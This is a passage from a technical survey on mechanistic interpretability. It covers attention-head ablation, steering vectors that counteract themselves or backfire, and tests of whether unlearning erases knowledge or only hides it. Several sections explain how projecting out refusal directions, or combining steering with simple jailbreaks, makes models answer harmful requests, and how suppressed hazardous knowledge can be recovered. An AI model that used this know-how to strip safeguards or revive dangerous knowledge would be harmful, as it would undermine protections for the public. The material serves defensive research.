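Ablation can also make a model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found that removing carefully selected attention heads made the model less likely to comply with jailbreaks and mostly preserved its behavior on harmless requests. Scaling the heads' output up or down had weak and inconsistent effects, even for heads that mattered when removed completely. Halving a head's output may therefore be a poor test of what removing it will do.

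These experiments are closer to dangerous capabilities than those on names or arithmetic, but they concern whether a model complies with a request. None tested whether ablation can remove the knowledge needed for a harmful answer.

### A protocol for removing a behavior

The order of the steps matters because several of them help prevent choosing components based on the results those components are supposed to explain.

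1. **Divide the prompts first.** Use separate prompts to find components, to decide how many to remove, and to test the result. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu divided 748 questions for each behavior into five sets that did not overlap, and kept 300 of them for the final tests of behavior.
2. **Score every candidate with its sign.** *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns against relying on accuracy here, because it cannot register further damage once it has reached its floor. The paper adds that code can easily ablate the wrong quantity, so it is worth confirming that the intended output, and only that output, has changed.
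3. **Fix the roles.** List the supporting and opposing components before running the main ablations, and do not move a component to the other list because its result was unexpected.
4. **Remove the groups separately and together.** Ablate the supporters, the opponents and then both, as Wang did, and use freezing or pinning to look for backups if removing the supporters does less than expected. Individual results cannot replace this step. In 171 of 185 cases tested for *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), differences between hypotheses about how two heads interact were more than ten times as large, in mean square, when both heads changed as when only one did.
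5. **Compare with random sets.** Match them to the chosen set in number, and preferably in layer and size of output. Pandey, for example, matched random heads by the size of their output weights.
6. **Repeat the test on new prompts.** Include other phrasings of the same behavior, such as a user who objects without proposing an answer. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* cautions that an effect can replicate on new prompts even when its apparent specificity to one task does not.
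7. **Measure the damage elsewhere.** Report kill and net together, along with the kill on each of the other tasks, because an average can hide serious damage to one of them. The other tasks should include ordinary text, tasks that resemble the target, and refusals of harmful requests.
8. **Let the model write complete answers.** A change in the logit of one token may not survive over a whole reply, and a model that produces nonsense may get a low score for sycophancy or toxicity. Judge the coherence of the answers separately from the behavior, and compare them with answers from the intact model and from the models with random ablations.

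## Steering when the model counteracts the change

When steering changes a model's activations, later components respond to the change and can partly undo it, much as self-repair can hide the effect of an ablation.

### Adding a direction and projecting it out

Most steering vectors are differences between two averages. The experimenter records a model's activations on examples that show a behavior and on examples that don't, then subtracts the second average from the first to get a vector v. Steering usually adds this vector to the activation h:

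h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A positive α should produce more of the behavior and a negative α should produce less. The other operation, projection, removes whatever the activation already contains along v:

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1.

Adding a direction to a model's activations tests whether the direction is sufficient for a behavior, and projecting it out tests whether it is necessary. Suppose harmful requests give an activation of 5 along a refusal direction, and harmless requests give 1. Adding 4 takes harmless requests to 5, which may be enough to make the model refuse them. Projection sets both values to 0, but the model may still refuse harmful requests if it also represents harmfulness along a second direction.

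Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared adding a direction with projecting it out for two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough for both operations. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and projecting it out made them answer harmful ones.

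The other kind of refusal came from an instruction to refuse every request. The researchers extracted up to five directions from pairs of responses to the same harmless question, one a refusal and the other an answer. In Llama, projecting out more directions helped up to about three, but even five did not stop the refusals. In Qwen, projection affected refusals but also made many responses incoherent. The direction for safety refusals had little effect on instructed ones, so the two kinds probably rely on different representations.

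The comparison somewhat favored adding, because the researchers tuned its layer and strength but applied projection to a fixed range of layers. They also recorded activations at the end of responses, so the activations may reflect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. Later layers may also rebuild the signal after the projection.

### Directions that detect a concept but push against it

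A vector built from examples of a behavior ought to produce more of that behavior when α is positive. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found many vectors in the outputs of attention heads that reliably do the opposite. An inverted steering vector has to meet three conditions:

- It separates examples with the concept from examples without it, and the examples with the concept score higher. The usual requirement was that a random example with the concept outscored a random one without it at least 85% of the time.
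- Adding it makes the model express the concept less, and subtracting it makes the model express the concept more.
- The effect changes steadily with α, as measured by a rank correlation between α and the model's average score. A correlation of −1 means that every increase in α lowers the score.

The size of the inverted effect is

effect = (highest average score with α ≤ 0) − (lowest average score with α ≥ 0)

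The calculation excludes steering strengths at which the model's answers break down. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B separated the examples correctly 97% of the time but had an inverted effect of 0.5 and a rank correlation of −1.

Torop and colleagues found inverted vectors for all five concepts they tested (wealth-seeking, truthfulness, refusal, short-sightedness and willingness to accept correction) in each of three models. In one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, they counted 529 vectors from attention heads and 91 from the outputs of whole layers that had a rank correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction, across all five concepts.

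| Minimum effect | Inverted, heads | Regular, heads | Inverted, layers | Regular, layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85 | 95 | 4 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 42 | 52 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 32 | 0 | 8 |

Inverted vectors were almost as common as regular ones among heads but rare in layer outputs, so the problem mainly affects methods that steer individual heads.

An opposing head could produce this pattern. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small writes the negative of the "Mary" direction when earlier layers predict "Mary". A vector computed from its output would therefore detect that prediction well, but adding the vector would make "Mary" less likely. If the heads with inverted vectors work the same way, ablating them should make the model express the concept more.

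Torop and colleagues looked instead at what steering one head does to later heads that also detect the concept. They measured how far each later head's output moved along its own concept vector:

response = (average change in the later head's score) / (standard deviation of that score across prompts)

They then calculated how this response changed with α and averaged the result over the later heads. Regular vectors moved the later heads as if the concept were present, and inverted vectors moved them as if it were absent. The sign of this average correctly classified 82% of 90 vectors, half of which were inverted. They measured this at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Torop and colleagues treat it as a way to identify inverted vectors, not as an explanation of them.

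The test requires no generated text, so checking one head at 21 strengths took 74 seconds, compared with an estimated hour for generating the responses. Torop and colleagues used it to correct Inference-Time Intervention, which steers the heads that best detect a concept and gives them all the same sign. Reversing the sign for heads with a negative average improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The three failures were all in Qwen. In one, the correction reduced a truthfulness score from 0.91 to 0.86 when the aim was to raise it.

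Adding a direction that detects a concept can therefore make the model express that concept less. For example, if someone finds a direction that detects power-seeking and subtracts it to make a model safer, the model could seek power more.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many individual prompts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behavior and personality. They built the vectors from seven types of prompt, and every type had a positive average effect. But steering lowered the logit of the desired answer relative to the other answer in 29% to 43% of samples, depending on the prompt type. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. These figures count decreases of any size.

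Opposing components are one possible cause, but Braun and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that some behaviors do not correspond to a consistent direction. In an invented two-dimensional example, suppose the activation differences between showing and not showing the behavior are (3, 1), (2, 1) and (−1, 1) on three prompts. Their average is about (1.33, 1). This points the right way for the first two prompts, but its dot product with the third difference is −0.33, so steering along it moves the third prompt slightly away from the behavior.

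The data fit this account. Steering worked better on datasets where the differences for individual prompts pointed in similar directions. It also worked better where the activations with and without the behavior were further apart along the steering vector, as measured by

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. Vectors built for the same behavior from different prompt types could also point in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86.

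These correlations do not rule out opposing components, which might respond on some prompts and not others. Freezing the suspected components at their unsteered outputs would help distinguish the explanations. If these components cause the reversal, steering should then move the affected prompts in the intended direction. However, an inconsistent direction does not explain inverted vectors well, because inverted vectors separate the examples well and reverse the average effect.

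### Layers that pull activations back

Later layers can also weaken a steering vector without opposing the behavior it targets. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer writes to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two outputs have the same length, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one wrote.

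Patrawala and colleagues found that, during ordinary runs, a layer corrects the previous layer's output on nearly every token. When they changed the size of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The correction reversed some directions almost completely and reinforced a smaller set. They suggest that it helps explain why steering often needs very large vectors. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so it is separate from the negative heads in that model.

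Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* that models barely respond to small changes in the residual stream. Models resisted a change more when it mixed two directions taken from contrasting prompts than when it followed only one. A steering vector that accidentally combines several concepts might therefore need to be stronger than one that represents a single concept.

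A related account describes the activations as occupying separate stable regions. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, rotated an activation x towards another direction û, at right angles to it, without changing its length:

x(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + û sin θ)

Finlayson and colleagues passed each rotated activation through several layers and measured how quickly the output changed with the angle θ. The output changed slowly near activations from real text and quickly between them. The layers therefore bring nearby activations closer together and push different groups apart. They call the regions where the output changes slowly basins, and propose that steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another.

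One study of Llama 3 8B Instruct found one basin for refusals and one for compliant answers. Moving only the first response token into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. Later tokens tended to fall in that basin without further steering.

On this account, a vector can fail because it stops short of the next basin or overshoots it. Finlayson and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by steering English text towards Chinese. They compared fixed strengths with a method that chooses a strength for each activation that moves it into the neighboring basin. The table shows the percentage of next tokens that were Chinese or belonged to another language; the rest were tokens such as punctuation.

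| Choice of strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Other language, Wikipedia | Chinese, web text | Other language, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adapted to each activation | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each activation | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Adapting the steering strength beat the tuned fixed strength by only 1 percentage point on Wikipedia and 3 on other web text. The results support the account but don't show that basins explain most steering failures.

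Basins and proportional correction predict different effects from increasing the steering strength. If later layers always remove half of the added vector, doubling the strength doubles what remains. If the layers pull the activation back to its original basin, very little should change until the vector is strong enough to push the activation across the boundary, and then the behavior should change abruptly. Neither case requires a component that specifically opposes refusal or Chinese, so a weak response to steering does not by itself show that an opposing component exists.

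### Recovering in the middle of an answer

A model can also return to its original task partway through a steered answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain various topics while steering them at every token with a learned feature unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. The model wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and went on to explain probability. An AI judge scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

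McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. In their tests, 3.8% of steered responses from Llama-3.3-70B explicitly started again and improved, compared with less than 1% from the four smaller models. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. The rate was 3.6% for vectors built from Wikipedia articles, so the effect does not depend on learned features. The rate peaked at intermediate steering strengths, because weak steering left little to correct and strong steering produced repetitive text.

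The 3.8% counts only recoveries that the model announced. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader measure but did not rely on it, because their judge scored gradual returns to the topic much higher than a human did.

They also looked for features involved in the recovery by comparing answers paired with their own questions to answers paired with the wrong questions. Zeroing the 26 features they found lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features with similar activity gave 4.2%, within the margin of error of the original rate. On 20 new questions, the recovery rate started at 5.0%, and zeroing the 26 features cut it by 30% to 45%.

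This is good evidence that the features contribute to recovery, but most of the recovery remained without them. Their role is also unclear, because about half of them were at least as active on relevant answers as on off-topic ones, and zeroing either that group or the rest reduced recovery. McKenzie and colleagues therefore avoid calling the features off-topic detectors and do not claim to have found a circuit that monitors the model's output.

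The model may not need to detect the steering to restart its answer, because reading the off-topic text is evidently enough. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. Continued steering also makes the correction less successful. About 95% of the unsteered corrections improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones.

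Relevant text in the context accounts for about half of the improvement after a restart. Steered continuations had an average relevance score of 8.7 with no opening text and 30.4 after a relevant opening written by the unsteered model. After a restart, the steered model's own text scored 54.5. The other half may arise because the model's specific correction helps more than ordinary relevant text, or because internal components counteract the steering.

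Prompts can strengthen the effect. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic raised the recovery rate to 14.8%, so a safety vector that works with one set of instructions might work less well with another. But the experiments used mostly concrete, irrelevant topics, because models are worse at recognising abstract steering as abnormal. A vector for honesty or refusal is more abstract, so the recovery rate could be very different.

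### Side effects on refusal

Steering can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as openness, self-awareness and sycophancy in six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The tests used 100 harmful requests and two simple jailbreaks, one of which told the model to begin its answer with a particular sentence. Depending on the trait, steering raised the share of harmful answers by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50.

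Without a jailbreak, the change was usually less than 15 points, so steering and jailbreaks were much more harmful together. The direction of the change was hard to guess from the trait's name. For example, steering towards coordination with other AI systems made models more resistant.

Each vector's alignment with the model's refusal direction was a better predictor. For the jailbreak that dictated the first sentence, this alignment explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made harmful answers more common. Those that pointed towards it made harmful answers less common but could also make the model refuse harmless requests.

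To test whether this overlap causes the problem, Li and colleagues removed it from each vector before steering:

v_new = v − (v·r̂)r̂

where r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. This typically reduced the average change in harmful answers by only 15% to 25%. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points under the jailbreak with the dictated first sentence. The overlap is therefore a useful warning sign, but removing it leaves most of the side effect in place.

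Li and colleagues give two possible explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, of which they removed only one, or later layers may regenerate the refusal signal from what remains of the vector. One direction can be sufficient to control refusal without being the only one that affects it, so the first explanation is compatible with the finding that one direction controls safety refusals. Measuring the refusal direction in later layers after adding the corrected vector would help test the second.

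### Acting on both sides

DPO reduced toxicity by changing both supporting and opposing neurons. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, applied a similar idea to steering, using learned features at every layer of the model. Their method makes two changes while the model writes:

1. It sets features that support a harmful answer to zero. To find them, it lets the unsteered model begin an answer to the same prompt and calculates which features contributed most to that beginning.
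2. For a limited number of tokens at the start, it adds to a fixed set of features that are more active in refusals than in ordinary answers or harmful ones.

The researchers tested REINS on harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks. The table shows what happened to Qwen3.5-4B-Base's answers under REINS and under two earlier methods that also steer learned features. "Collapsed" means the model produced degenerate text.

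| Method | Harmful | Clear refusal | Other safe answer | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Refusal-SAE | 65.0% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 19.0% |
| CorrSteer-A | 43.7% | 23.7% | 12.3% | 20.3% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% |

Each half of REINS was less effective alone. Suppressing the harmful features reduced harmful answers but mostly replaced them with safe answers that were not refusals. Adding the refusal features produced more refusals but left many harmful answers. These results support combining the two interventions, but they do not show that the two sets of features oppose each other in the unsteered model.

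REINS also changed 26.4% of outputs on unrelated prompts and lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 50.0% to 45.4%. Ding and colleagues added a gate that compares a prompt's features with those typical of harmful prompts and steers only if the two are similar enough. With the gate, REINS changed 0.1% of outputs on unrelated prompts and the MMLU-Pro score recovered to 49.9%, while the rate of harmful answers stayed at 26.7%.

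The starting rate of 90.3% is unusually high because the researchers revised the prompts until this same model often answered them harmfully. The model is also a base model, without the safety training that chat models normally receive. REINS transferred to three existing sets of harmful requests, where the unsteered model gave harmful answers about half the time. REINS leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any dangerous knowledge is still there when the steering is off.

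### Testing a steering vector

A steering test should cover positive and negative values of α, in steps small enough to show where the behavior changes. Several patterns in the results can help in choosing what to test next.

| Result | Possible explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the vector weakens the behavior and subtracting it strengthens it | Inverted vector | Reverse the sign, and ablate the head to see whether it opposes the behavior |
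| The effect grows steadily but is smaller than expected | Later components remove part of the vector | Freeze suspected components at their unsteered outputs |
| Nothing happens until the behavior changes abruptly | The activation crosses into another basin | Choose the strength separately for each prompt |
| The average improves but many prompts move the wrong way | Inconsistent direction, or opposition on some prompts | Check d′ and the agreement between prompts, then freeze suspected components |
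| The answer starts as intended but later returns to the original behavior | Recovery in the text | Give an unsteered model the same opening |

As with ablation, a steering study needs to report the average effect along with the share of prompts on which the behavior moved the wrong way and the result of a control that steers with a random vector of the same length.

The tests also need complete answers, with refusals, other safe answers and collapsed text counted separately.

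Any steering vector, even one for a trait that seems unrelated to safety, also needs testing on harmful requests and on harmless requests that resemble them. The harmful requests should include simple jailbreaks, because Li and colleagues found much larger changes with jailbreaks than without.

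## Checking whether unlearning erased or only suppressed knowledge

Unlike steering, unlearning usually changes the model's weights. But most methods only train the model to stop giving certain answers, and it can learn to do that while keeping the knowledge behind them.

Suppose the components that store a fact contribute +5 to the readout for the right answer, and the rest of the model contributes −1, for a total of 4. Unlearning has to lower the readout to −1. It can reduce the stored contribution from +5 to 0, or leave that contribution alone and train other components to contribute a further −5. The loss depends only on the output, so it is equally low either way. But if the fact was only suppressed, further training that weakens the new opposition from −5 to −1 returns the readout to 3 without the model relearning the fact.

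Adding opposition may also be easier than weakening the components that store a fact. Those components often help with other facts, so weakening them can damage knowledge the model is supposed to keep.

Knowledge can also stay hidden without any suppressor. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, consider a direction in the final vector that adds nearly the same amount to every logit, like the directions that entropy neurons write to. If only this direction carries the answer, then

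information about the answer in the output ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

μ is the average position along the direction for each possible answer, and ε is how far the direction's effect on any logit departs from a uniform shift. When ε is 0, the output contains no information about the answer, however much the hidden state contains. The proof shows that knowledge can remain intact without affecting the output, but not that unlearning causes this in practice.

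### The main methods

Unlearning experiments use a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. Four methods appear in most of the studies below:

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, raising the model's loss on the forget set.
- Gradient difference does the same, but also trains normally on the retain set.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts DPO by treating the forget set's answers as ones to avoid, without supplying preferred answers.
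- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random direction and keeps its activations on the retain set close to their original values.

RMU is the only one of these methods that targets activations directly, but scrambling the activations at one layer can leave the knowledge stored in the model's weights intact.

### Counting lost support and added opposition

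Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured whether unlearning weakens the neurons that support an answer or strengthens the ones that oppose it. They gave each neuron an attribution score:

A = h × ∂P/∂h

This is the attribution patching estimate for replacing the neuron's activation h at one token with zero. The readout is P, the probability of the answer that the model should forget, so a neuron with a positive score supports that answer and one with a negative score opposes it. "Neuron" here includes single numbers in the attention queries, keys, values and outputs, as well as in the MLPs.

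A neuron has a different score at each token, so they took its highest and lowest scores on each question and compared them before and after unlearning:

lost support = average of (highest score before − highest score after)

added opposition = average of (lowest score before − lowest score after)

A neuron whose score falls from +0.30 to +0.25 has lost 0.05 of support, and one whose score falls from −0.02 to −0.20 has added 0.18 of opposition. Increases in score count as zero, and any part of a drop that falls below zero does not count as lost support.

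Yang, Kim and colleagues then ranked the neurons separately on each measure and added up the largest values. For most unlearning methods, the added opposition was much larger than the lost support. They call the neurons that acquire this opposition spurious unlearning neurons, because these neurons hide the knowledge without erasing it.

After unlearning with gradient difference, support fell mainly in the last layers, while most of the new opposition appeared in the queries and keys, which control where attention heads attend. The new opposing components may therefore work by stopping heads from retrieving the relevant information, unlike the suppression neurons that form in ordinary training.

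### What comes back after retraining

If suppressors are hiding the knowledge, further training may disturb them and let it reappear. Yang, Kim and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2 3B with multiple-choice questions about celebrities, such as which country a politician comes from. They retrained each unlearned model on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tested it on the rest. Separately, they retrained each model on 1,000 general instructions unrelated to the forget set.

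The table shows the percentage of forgotten questions that the model answered correctly after retraining. SSIUU is the method that Yang, Kim and colleagues propose. The second column gives accuracy on other celebrity facts before retraining. The original model's accuracy on those facts was 89.22%.

| Method | Other facts kept | A tenth of the forget set | Three tenths | Unrelated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
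| Gradient ascent | 58.41% | 68.42% | 73.33% | 16.71% |
| Gradient difference | 81.03% | 48.13% | 54.76% | 33.33% |
| NPO | 77.59% | 18.33% | 18.75% | 18.62% |
| RMU | 77.80% | 52.63% | 75.53% | 14.29% |
| SSIUU | 84.70% | 14.81% | 14.29% | 13.33% |

Every model started this test at 0% accuracy, partly because of how the researchers selected the questions. They stopped unlearning when accuracy fell to 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three options, and then kept only the questions the model got wrong.

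The recovery after gradient ascent is still hard to explain unless much of the knowledge survived. A few facts about some celebrities cannot teach a model the facts about others, yet accuracy on the others rose to about twice the guessing rate. The result for gradient difference is less clear. The forget set had about 33 questions (5% of 664), and the test used fewer, so one question could change a score by several percentage points.

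Training on unrelated instructions did not raise any Llama model's accuracy above the guessing rate, but it raised Qwen-2.5 3B's accuracy to 63.64% after unlearning by gradient ascent. This recovery is stronger evidence of suppression than recovery after related training would be, because general instructions are unlikely to contain the missing answers.

### Penalising new opposition

SSIUU adds a penalty to gradient difference:

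loss = gradient-difference loss + λ · Σ (A_now − A_previous)²

The sum covers the parameters that currently have negative attribution. To save computing time, attribution is calculated as each parameter multiplied by its gradient. A_previous is the attribution one training step earlier, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Strengthening opponents increases the penalty, so training is more likely to lower the answer's probability by weakening its supporters.

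When the strength λ was 0.0001, the unlearned model remained vulnerable to retraining, and at 0.01 its accuracy on other facts began to fall. Yang, Kim and colleagues used 0.001 for the celebrity questions. Because the formula compares each step with the previous one rather than with the original model, opposition could still build up slowly.

SSIUU adds a penalty to gradient difference, so the fairest comparison is between those two methods. After retraining on a tenth of the forget set, accuracy was lower with the penalty, falling from 48.13% to 14.81% in Llama and from 27.78% to 4.76% in Qwen. NPO, which doesn't use the penalty, reached 18.33% in Llama, so SSIUU was only slightly better than the best existing method on this test.

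A result below 33% does not prove that the facts were erased either. A model that had lost them would guess, and retraining might shift some of its guesses to the right answer. If a model stays well below the guessing rate, it may have kept the same wrong answers, or something may still be steering it away from the right ones.

The penalty helped less on TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors that researchers first teach to a model and then try to make it forget. The score measures how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones. After retraining on a tenth of the forget set, the score rose from 17.75 to 31.82 with SSIUU and from 19.32 to 45.41 with gradient difference. After retraining on unrelated instructions, the two methods performed almost equally.

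### How far to trust the attribution

The scores share the general weaknesses of gradient estimates, and using probability as the readout adds another. Suppose the answer is a single token and a neuron changes only that token's logit. The neuron's attribution is its contribution to the logit multiplied by P(1 − P), where P is the probability of the answer. This factor is about 0.01 when P is 99% and 0.21 when P is 30%. If unlearning lowers P from 99% to 30%, a neuron that already opposed the answer slightly and hasn't changed will seem to oppose it about 21 times as strongly.

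The same effect makes supporters look stronger, and Yang, Kim and colleagues found that gradient difference increased both positive and negative attributions. They interpret this as competition between the two groups, but it may be partly a side effect of the lower probability. Their totals count growth in opposition in full and growth in support as zero, so this effect could also contribute to the imbalance they report.

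Repeating the measurement with a logit difference would largely avoid the problem. A more direct test would be to ablate the neurons whose opposition increased most and see whether the forgotten answers return. Without that test, the attribution is good evidence of where to look for suppressors, but it does not show that particular neurons are suppressing the knowledge.

The retraining results and another of the paper's checks do not depend on the attribution scores. That check reads the model's preference between the right answer and a random wrong one from its intermediate layers. After unlearning with gradient difference, layers 18 to 27 favored the right answer only about 20% of the time. A model with no information about the answer would favor it about half the time, so the unlearned model probably still held information that steered it away from the right answer. After SSIUU, the layers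 favored the right answer close to 50% of the time.

### When two features share a direction

Tracing exactly how a large model hides a fact is hard, so Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, used a small autoencoder in which they could measure every contribution. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Theirs compressed 16 features into four numbers, so some features had to share space. They placed two of the features, A and B, in opposite directions along the same line.

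Removing that line erased B but also removed A's contribution, and the average error in reconstructing A rose from 0.0203 to 0.0457. A model can avoid this loss of accuracy by suppressing B at the output. Samanta and colleagues froze the encoder, the half of the network that compresses the input, and trained the other half to keep B's output small. Detection of B fell to chance, and A was unaffected.

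The output for B is a score z, with negative values replaced by zero. For an input that contains only one feature, at strength m, the score is

z = qm + b for feature B

z = −qm + b for feature A

Here q is how strongly B raises its own score, and b is a constant bias. In all 100 models with A and B in opposite directions, q was still positive after suppression. The models could still distinguish B from A, but the score was usually below zero, so the output was zero.

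Restoring only b to its earlier value raised the detection AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. AUROC is the chance that a random input containing B gets a higher output than a random input without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The recovery was incomplete. At a threshold that gave false alarms on about 1% of inputs without B, the restored output detected 35.5% of inputs with B.

A simpler test, which tries to reveal the hidden signal by ignoring the scores' minus signs, gives a false recovery. Suppose qm is 0.3 and b is −0.5, so that B alone gives a score of −0.2 and A alone gives −0.8. Without the minus signs, the output would rise to 0.2 for B but to 0.8 for A, so the output meant to indicate B would be stronger when B was absent.

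On inputs that contained B, this trick had an average error of 0.229, almost as low as the 0.223 from restoring the bias. On inputs without B, its average error was 0.912, compared with 0.0014 for restoring the bias. An experimenter who tested only inputs containing B would have concluded that both methods recovered it. The same mistake is possible with a language model if an intervention makes a forgotten answer more likely on every question, including questions where that answer is wrong.

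The signal can weaken if training also changes the encoder. When Samanta and colleagues trained both halves of the network at the same rate, the strength of B's contribution fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped. Training on only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B, had almost the same effect. B was interfering with the reconstruction of the other features, so training reduced its contribution. When the researchers removed B from the training inputs, its contribution did not shrink.

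Even then, some information remained. A linear probe of the compressed state scored 0.508, which is almost chance, but a more flexible probe built from decision trees scored 0.718, down from 0.931 before suppression. The remaining signal was fragile, since adding a small amount of noise lowered the 0.718 to 0.506. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is gone.

The network is tiny and its features are artificial, so the study shows what can happen but not how often it happens in language models. Restoring the bias also requires a saved copy of its earlier value, and in a network with one more layer, it raised detection to only 0.538.

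### Comparing with a model that never learned the facts

Retraining and probes are easier to interpret with a reference model that never had the knowledge. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use one as a baseline. They insert hidden states from another model into the original model, which still knows the fact, and measure how much the log-probability of the answer falls. For each layer,

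share erased = (fall with the unlearned model's state) / (fall with the never-trained model's state)

This share is limited to between 0 and 1, then averaged over the layers that carry the fact, with more weight on layers where the never-trained model's state lowers the answer's log-probability more. In one example, where the answer was "historical fiction", the never-trained model's state at layer 13 lowered the log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's state lowered it by 0.299, so the share erased at that layer was 23%.

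Reading the same hidden states directly through the unembedding gave an overall erased share of 0.801, compared with 0.209 by patching. Unlearning had apparently changed the form of the information without removing it, so the original model's later layers could still decode it but the unembedding alone could not.

Lee and colleagues tested their score on 1-billion-parameter models that had learned about the TOFU authors. The score almost perfectly separated models trained with the forget set from models trained without it (AUROC 0.971), and the best dividing line was 0.77. They then compared the best version of each of eight unlearning methods. Gradient difference scored 0.515, NPO 0.619 and RMU 0.667, and only two methods scored above 0.77. Most of these methods therefore seem to erase part of the knowledge and leave the rest recoverable.

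The original model has learned the fact, so it may supply part of the answer itself. *TULIP* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting the hidden state into a model that never learned the fact. If that model produces the answer, the inserted state must have carried it. Beyond a certain layer, which varied widely from token to token, this model could read out the answer as well as the original model. Unlearning should therefore target the earlier computation that forms the answer, and can leave the later readout intact.

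Older evidence suggests one reason the erasure was partial. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) restored selected activations and parameters in two unlearned 7-billion-parameter models. According to Lee and colleagues, unlearning had changed how strongly MLP neurons in the final layers activated, but not the vectors those neurons write. DPO lowered toxicity in much the same way.

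Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, argue that some unlearning alters the knowledge itself rather than only suppressing it. They asked four models about Harry Potter and US senators, and scored each prompt by how closely the names in it were connected in the source texts. Before unlearning, the models recalled well-connected facts more often than poorly connected ones. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, they recalled well-connected facts less often than poorly connected ones. Shah and colleagues reason that suppressing the output would weaken this relationship but not reverse it.

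A suppressor that responds to well-connected names could also reverse it. The paper's follow-up test at least partly supports this explanation. Rewording well-connected prompts to mention fewer such names raised factual recall after gradient ascent from 37% to 62%, so much of the knowledge was evidently still available.

### Hazardous knowledge

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. According to *ICCU* (2026), it has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The questions cover knowledge that is related to dangerous work but relatively harmless in itself, which lets researchers publish them. A model's score is therefore indirect evidence of whether it knows more dangerous material.

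A low score can't show that the knowledge is gone. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47%, almost the guessing rate, without changing any weights. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) inserts small adapters that push activations away from a state favoring the original answer, and removing the adapters restores the original model. As with REINS, anyone with access to the weights could recover the knowledge by switching off either intervention.

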